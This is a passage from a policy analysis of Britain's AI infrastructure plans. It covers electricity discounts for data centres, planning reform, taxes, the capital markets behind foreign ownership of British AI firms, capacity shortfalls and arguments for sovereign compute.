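The government had offered cheaper electricity before the pause. Under the plan DSIT published in November 2025, from April 2027 data centres in AI Growth Zones will get discounts of up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Ministers will review the scheme in 2030. The zones in Oxfordshire and Wales get no discount, and none of the first five zones was in Cumbria.

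The locations make sense. On windy days Scotland can produce more power than the cables to England can carry, so the system operator pays wind farms there to switch off and power stations further south to replace them. A data centre in Lanarkshire can use some of the power that would otherwise be wasted. The government plans to fund the discount from the resulting savings, and says other customers won't pay more. That will be true only if data centres use power when there is too much of it, but they also run on calm days, when they save the grid very little.

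For the 100 MW example, the full Scottish discount is worth £21 million a year and the North East's about £12 million. For Stargate UK's first 8,000 chips, the North East discount would have been worth about £2 million a year. If a data centre's owner would otherwise pay 25p per kWh, the Scottish discount closes only 13% of the gap with the United States, but a third of the gap with France. At 12p, it closes about 40% of the American gap. The discount could therefore help Lanarkshire compete for customers who want to be in Europe, but it is much less likely to bring the training of large models from America.

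Data centres fall outside the British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme, which cuts electricity costs for manufacturers. This is because the scheme selects firms by industry codes, which techUK said predate the internet. The October 2026 Budget included lower electricity costs for "eligible businesses". UKERC's *Energy Bills After the Budget* (2026) welcomed this but called for more lasting reform. Extending such schemes to data centres would be politically awkward, because some of the world's richest companies would get a discount while households faced higher bills.

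In January 2025 the government also set up an AI Energy Council, chaired jointly by Miliband and Peter Kyle, to bring together energy companies, regulators and technology firms. Miliband's role made sense because his department was responsible for both the levies and the rules on connections. He also believed that more clean power was the way to bring prices down, so the council was unlikely to challenge net-zero policy. The council could identify problems, but network companies still had to build the substations. In 2026 Clifford judged that energy was the area of his plan that had progressed least.

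## Do planning rules, taxes and capital markets hold back AI investment in Britain?

Lynn thinks Britain makes it too hard for data centres to get planning permission, and for startups to find staff they can afford and investors willing to wait for a profit. He is partly right about planning, although permission is now easier to get than power. Tax matters less than he suggests, especially for data centres. The shortage of British capital mostly affects who owns the country's AI companies.

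### How a data centre gets permission

Most developers apply to the local council, which judges the scheme against its own plan for the area and against national policy. If the council refuses, the developer can appeal, and ministers can decide the appeal themselves. They can also "call in" an application, which means they decide it instead of the council.

Developers of very large data centres in England can now instead ask a minister to treat the scheme as a nationally significant infrastructure project, a category that Parliament created for things like power stations and motorways. Planning inspectors then examine the scheme, and a minister decides whether to grant a single order that replaces several permissions. This should take about 18 months but often takes longer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wanted to cut it to 12. Applying to a council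 that supports the project can be quicker.

The government has changed planning rules a good deal since January 2025. In October 2025 it moved to open the national planning route for major infrastructure to data centres, according to techUK's *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure*. The Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law that December, limits repeated court challenges to national projects. Councils in England must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026).

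The most important document, the national policy statement that sets out how inspectors and ministers should judge data centre schemes, is still a draft. In November 2025 DSIT promised to consult on it within three months, but the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) did not come out until 28 October 2026. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027. A committee of MPs began examining the draft on 4 December, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026).

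The draft opens the national planning route to data centres above 100 MW and tells ministers to presume in favour of consent. Developers have to ask for this route, so *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) slightly overstates the change when it objects that the biggest projects are taken away from councils altogether. But many developers could ask for it. Alexander counted 5.3 GW of projects planned by established data-centre operators, and 73% of that capacity is in sites above 100 MW.

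### Is planning the real obstacle?

Ministers can still get planning decisions wrong. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, overruled Buckinghamshire Council's refusal of a data centre on a former landfill site at Iver, west of London. Campaigners went to court. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a legal error over the scheme's environmental assessment and that the permission should not stand, so overruling the council had saved no time.

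Councils have approved other large schemes. Hertsmere Borough Council approved one at South Mimms, north of London, in January 2025, and the American operator Equinix announced a £3.9 billion project there that October. BNP Paribas Real Estate's *Data Centres Are the Engines of Modern Life* (2025) called South Mimms "a rare thing" because it had both planning permission and a confirmed power connection. North Lincolnshire Council has approved a much bigger campus, of about 1 GW, near the village of Elsham.

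The best reply to Lynn is that many developers have planning permission and still can't build. *UK Data Centre Building Capacity* (2026), by the property consultancy Savills, identifies power as the main constraint. It also reports a widening gap between the projects that have consent and those in operation, which it attributes to rising costs, scarce specialist workers and slow equipment deliveries. EuropeanPowell points out that ten large data centres in the North East had planning permission six months before the government made the area an AI Growth Zone. The zone therefore wasn't the reason they got permission, though it may still help them with power and electricity bills.

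Lynn could answer that substations and power lines need planning permission too. If objections delay a substation by three years, planning is part of the reason the data centre is short of power. This is probably the best version of his argument, and it suggests that reforming the rules for grid projects will matter more than giving data centres special treatment.

### The Data Centre Covenant

The government now wants commitments from data centres in return for its help. Under the voluntary covenant that HM Treasury published with the October 2026 Budget, "strategic" data centres that want faster grid connections have to agree a plan for substantial local investment and report their energy and water use every year. At new sites, at least one of every 1.3 units of electricity drawn should also reach the computers.

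Developers will probably accept the added costs of these conditions, because delay is so costly that even an expensive local plan would be worth it if power arrived a year sooner. It is less certain that ministers can supply the connections. "Exceptionally strategic" sites may generate their own power while they wait, for instance with gas turbines, as Clark and colleagues note. That would get round the queue but make the government's climate targets harder to meet.

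### Which taxes matter?

Labour has raised the main taxes on employing people and on selling a company, but it has kept a generous allowance for buying equipment.

| Tax or allowance | Before the October 2024 Budget | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer National Insurance | 13.8% of pay above £9,100 | 15% of pay above £5,000 |
| Capital gains tax, main higher rate | 20% | 24% |
| Capital gains tax on a founder's first £1m of qualifying gains | 10% | 18% |
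| Business rates on large properties in England | 54.6p per £1 of official rental value | 50.8p per £1, after a revaluation |
| Deduction for most new equipment | 100% in the first year | 100% in the first year |

The rise in National Insurance adds about £1,470 a year to the cost of employing an engineer on £80,000, or nearly 2% of salary. The government also raised the allowance employers can set against the tax from £5,000 to £10,500, so a startup with three such engineers pays slightly less than before, and one with ten pays about £9,200 more. Tax relief for research can be worth far more. A small, loss-making company that spends heavily on research can claim back up to 27p for each pound of qualifying costs, including engineers' pay.

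The complaint about capital gains tax is stronger. A founder who makes £10 million from selling a company would have paid about £1.9 million under the old rates and now pays about £2.3 million. An American founder may owe no federal tax on a gain of that size, though California would still tax it at up to 13.3%. Some founders could save a lot by moving before they sell. The government evidently sees this risk, since the covenant mentions further help in the Budget for founders who grow their companies in Britain.

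Britain's tax system is fairly generous to data centres. If the chips for a 100 MW site cost £2.6 billion, their owner can deduct the full amount from its taxable profits in the first year. At a corporation tax rate of 25%, this saves the company £650 million in tax, provided it has enough British profits to deduct the cost from. America allows the same immediate deduction, so neither country has an advantage here.

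Business rates, the tax on commercial property, are a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. DSIT expected each growth-zone site to pay £5 million to £10 million a year, less than 2% of the yearly cost of a 100 MW data centre full of AI chips. Expensive electricity adds at least five times as much. From April 2027 English councils can keep all the growth in business rates from the zones for 25 years, which gives them a reason to approve data centres, so the tax may help developers.

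No published study seems to link these taxes to where AI companies locate. The nearest good evidence is a 2016 paper in which Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva used patent records to test whether the most successful inventors avoid countries with high top rates of income tax. When the share of extra income that these inventors could keep fell by 10%, the number of foreign ones in a country fell by about 10%, but the number of home-grown ones fell by only 0.3%.

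The rise in the main rate of capital gains tax cut the share of a gain that founders keep from 80% to 76%, a fall of 5%. If founders behaved like these inventors, Britain would lose about 5% of its top foreign founders and hardly any of its top British ones. Founders may respond differently, and capital gains tax is easier to avoid by timing a move abroad. But many leading people in British AI come from abroad, so even this modest effect would matter.

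American states often offer tax breaks to data centres. The Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, a British research group, cites a study of about $10 billion worth of these projects. They received at least $811 million in tax relief and created an estimated 837 permanent jobs, which is nearly $1 million of relief per job. The study doesn't show how many of the data centres would have been built without the relief, so it is weak evidence that Britain should copy the policy.

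### Why do British AI companies end up with foreign owners?

A startup can often raise its first few million pounds in Britain, but raising hundreds of millions while it is still making a loss is harder. Few British funds can invest that much in one company, and British pension funds have put little money into startups. Founders therefore turn to American or Asian investors, sell to a larger company, or list their shares in New York, where more investors specialise in technology.

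The best-known example is DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. It had almost no revenue, and some of its main backers were already American. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, wanted to spend less time raising money and more time doing research. More pension money might have delayed the sale, but no British investor could have given DeepMind nearly as much computing power as Google could.

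By contrast, Arm, which designs the basic architecture of most smartphone chips, was profitable and had long been listed in London when the Japanese company SoftBank bought it in 2016 for £24 billion. London's problem was that investors there valued Arm less than SoftBank did, and shareholders accepted the offer because it was 43% above the market price. In 2023 SoftBank relisted Arm only in New York, although British ministers had lobbied for London. The flotation valued Arm at about $54 billion, and by mid-2024 it was worth well over $100 billion.

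Britain has since loosened its listing rules and exempted trading in newly listed companies' shares from stamp duty for three years. Seventeen pension providers promised in May 2025 to put 10% of their main funds into private assets by 2030, half of it in Britain. These changes should help a little. But Nscale, one of the companies at the centre of the government's plan, has looked to New York for its share sale, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

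British AI companies received $4.5 billion in private investment in 2024, the third-highest total in the world, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Chinese companies received $9.3 billion and American companies $109 billion. Investment per person was about five times as high in the United States as in Britain, and about ten times as high in Britain as in China. The figures exclude large companies' internal spending, such as Google's spending on DeepMind.

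Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software, raised $1.05 billion in a round led by SoftBank, equal to nearly a quarter of the British total. Good British companies can evidently raise large sums, but often from abroad. Whether this matters depends on the aim. DeepMind has kept its headquarters and much of its research in London under Google, so Britain has kept many of the jobs and skills but lost most of the profits and the final say over what DeepMind does with its work.

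### What has Britain built?

Britain has about 2 GW of data-centre capacity, as Clark and colleagues reported on 23 November 2026, up from 1.6 GW in 2024. The government says the country needs 6 GW by 2030, which would mean adding about 1 GW a year, roughly five times the recent rate. This understates the increase needed, because the target is for AI data centres and the 2 GW includes every kind.

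These figures are rough. The Office for National Statistics says no official source on data centres is regularly updated. Alexander independently counted sites listed on company websites and in trade directories, and found 2.1 GW at 154 sites, close to the official estimate. Only the Vantage campus near Cardiff was above 100 MW.

Science Works, a research group, found that only 13% of planned data centre capacity was under construction in October 2026, according to Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*. Alexander put all planned or announced projects at nearly 20 GW. If the 13% applies to that total, about 2.6 GW was under construction. Finishing all of it by 2030 would still leave Britain more than 1 GW short.

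Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton in Essex is a prominent project that has been delayed. When Starmer launched the plan in January 2025, Nscale intended to open the centre in 2026. Later in 2025, Microsoft agreed to lease computing capacity at the site, which was to house more than 23,000 NVIDIA chips. The opening date had moved to 2027 by the time Microsoft withdrew in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).

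Lanarkshire's plans are also in doubt. In July 2026 the Guardian alleged that an £8.2 billion Scottish development, apparently the one in the Lanarkshire zone, had misrepresented its plans to bring in a nuclear reactor's worth of power, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). The developer's £300 million of bank and public finance came a month later, so the allegation didn't stop the first stage, but it does make the full £8.2 billion look less certain.

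### Is there enough demand?

Science Works found that more than two-fifths of planned capacity has no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the research, told Koopman that demand for computing in Britain "might be low too". Alexander concludes that much of the existing capacity is unused. If so, faster planning and more substations would solve only part of the problem.

The property industry disagrees. Savills' *Spotlight* (2026) describes supply as exceptionally tight, with customers quickly taking up new space. Savills advises developers, so it has an interest in a busy market, but both accounts could be true. Customers can rent space and reserve electricity long before they install their computers. Computer Weekly found that large sites had done this from late 2023, booking more power while they waited for AI chips. So a building can be fully let and still use much less electricity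 than its stated capacity.

The lack of tenants is also hard to interpret. Some customers keep their contracts private, and others won't sign until the developer can promise a date for power. High electricity prices probably put off some as well. Low demand may be partly caused by the problems that ministers are trying to fix. But it would be rash to assume that customers will appear for all 20 GW, and a government should want to see signed contracts before it guarantees loans for data centres.

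### How can most of the plan be complete?

In January 2026 the government counted 38 of 50 actions as met. Building could still be slow, because the count gives each action equal weight and most were things ministers could do themselves, such as setting up a unit or publishing a strategy. Ministers can choose the area for a growth zone, but a data centre can't open there without private money, a customer and a working substation.

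Some delay is also to be expected, because large data centres take years to build. Few projects that began after January 2025 could be running by now, so it would be unfair to call the plan a failure on this evidence alone. But the Tony Blair Institute, which supports a large expansion, thought in July 2025 that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW by 2030, and the pace of building since then gives little reason to be more hopeful.

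### Does Britain need its own data centres?

Perhaps Britain doesn't need to host many data centres to gain from AI. They employ few people. The £10 billion campus at Blyth, for example, should create about 400 permanent jobs on site. A British hospital or law firm can use a model that runs in Norway. On this view, the government should judge its plan by research, skilled people and how well the rest of the economy uses AI.

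Chatham House makes a version of this argument. It expects AI to make intelligence cheap, so that the gains go to countries that can turn it into goods and services. For example, a drug company may get thousands of promising ideas from AI, but it still needs laboratories to test them. Chatham House therefore wants the government to clear bottlenecks in labs, factories and energy supply, and to make health data safely available for AI research. It also counts the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as a strength that money can't buy.

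But Chatham House does want enough computing capacity in Britain for critical services, with any surplus going to startups, universities and joint projects with allies. It doesn't say how many gigawatts that would take.

In *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute argues that Britain needs more computing power of its own. It says some data, such as health or national security records, is too sensitive to send abroad, and warns that in a shortage even friendly countries would serve their own users first. It also thinks that having this computing power will give Britain more influence over international AI rules, and that the country should be ready in case AI soon matches people at most mental work.

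The first two reasons are good but justify only enough capacity for sensitive and essential work. The argument about influence is weaker, since the AI Security Institute won its reputation while Britain had little computing power. The last reason could justify a great deal of building if AI advances as fast as many of its developers expect, because if Britain waited, it might then be too late to start. The Tony Blair Institute's judgement deserves some caution because one of its largest donors, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which sells AI computing.

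Even so, the institute doesn't think Britain should try to train the most advanced models. It suggests building 3 to 5 GW of AI capacity within a decade, from around ten large new data centres. If Britain had 5 GW by 2030, it would keep its share of the world's computing power at about 3%. The institute says this wouldn't make the country a superpower in training AI. Competing with America and China would take 15 to 30 GW, and the institute doubts that Britain could find the money, land or electricity.

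Neither proposal fully deals with who controls the computers and the models. Alexander found that large American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, dominate planned and announced data centres. Chatham House notes that in 2026 the United States temporarily restricted access to two leading AI models. A data centre in Essex would have been little help to a British customer who had lost access to the model. To be safe from such restrictions, Britain would also need models it can run without American permission, such as those that anyone can download.
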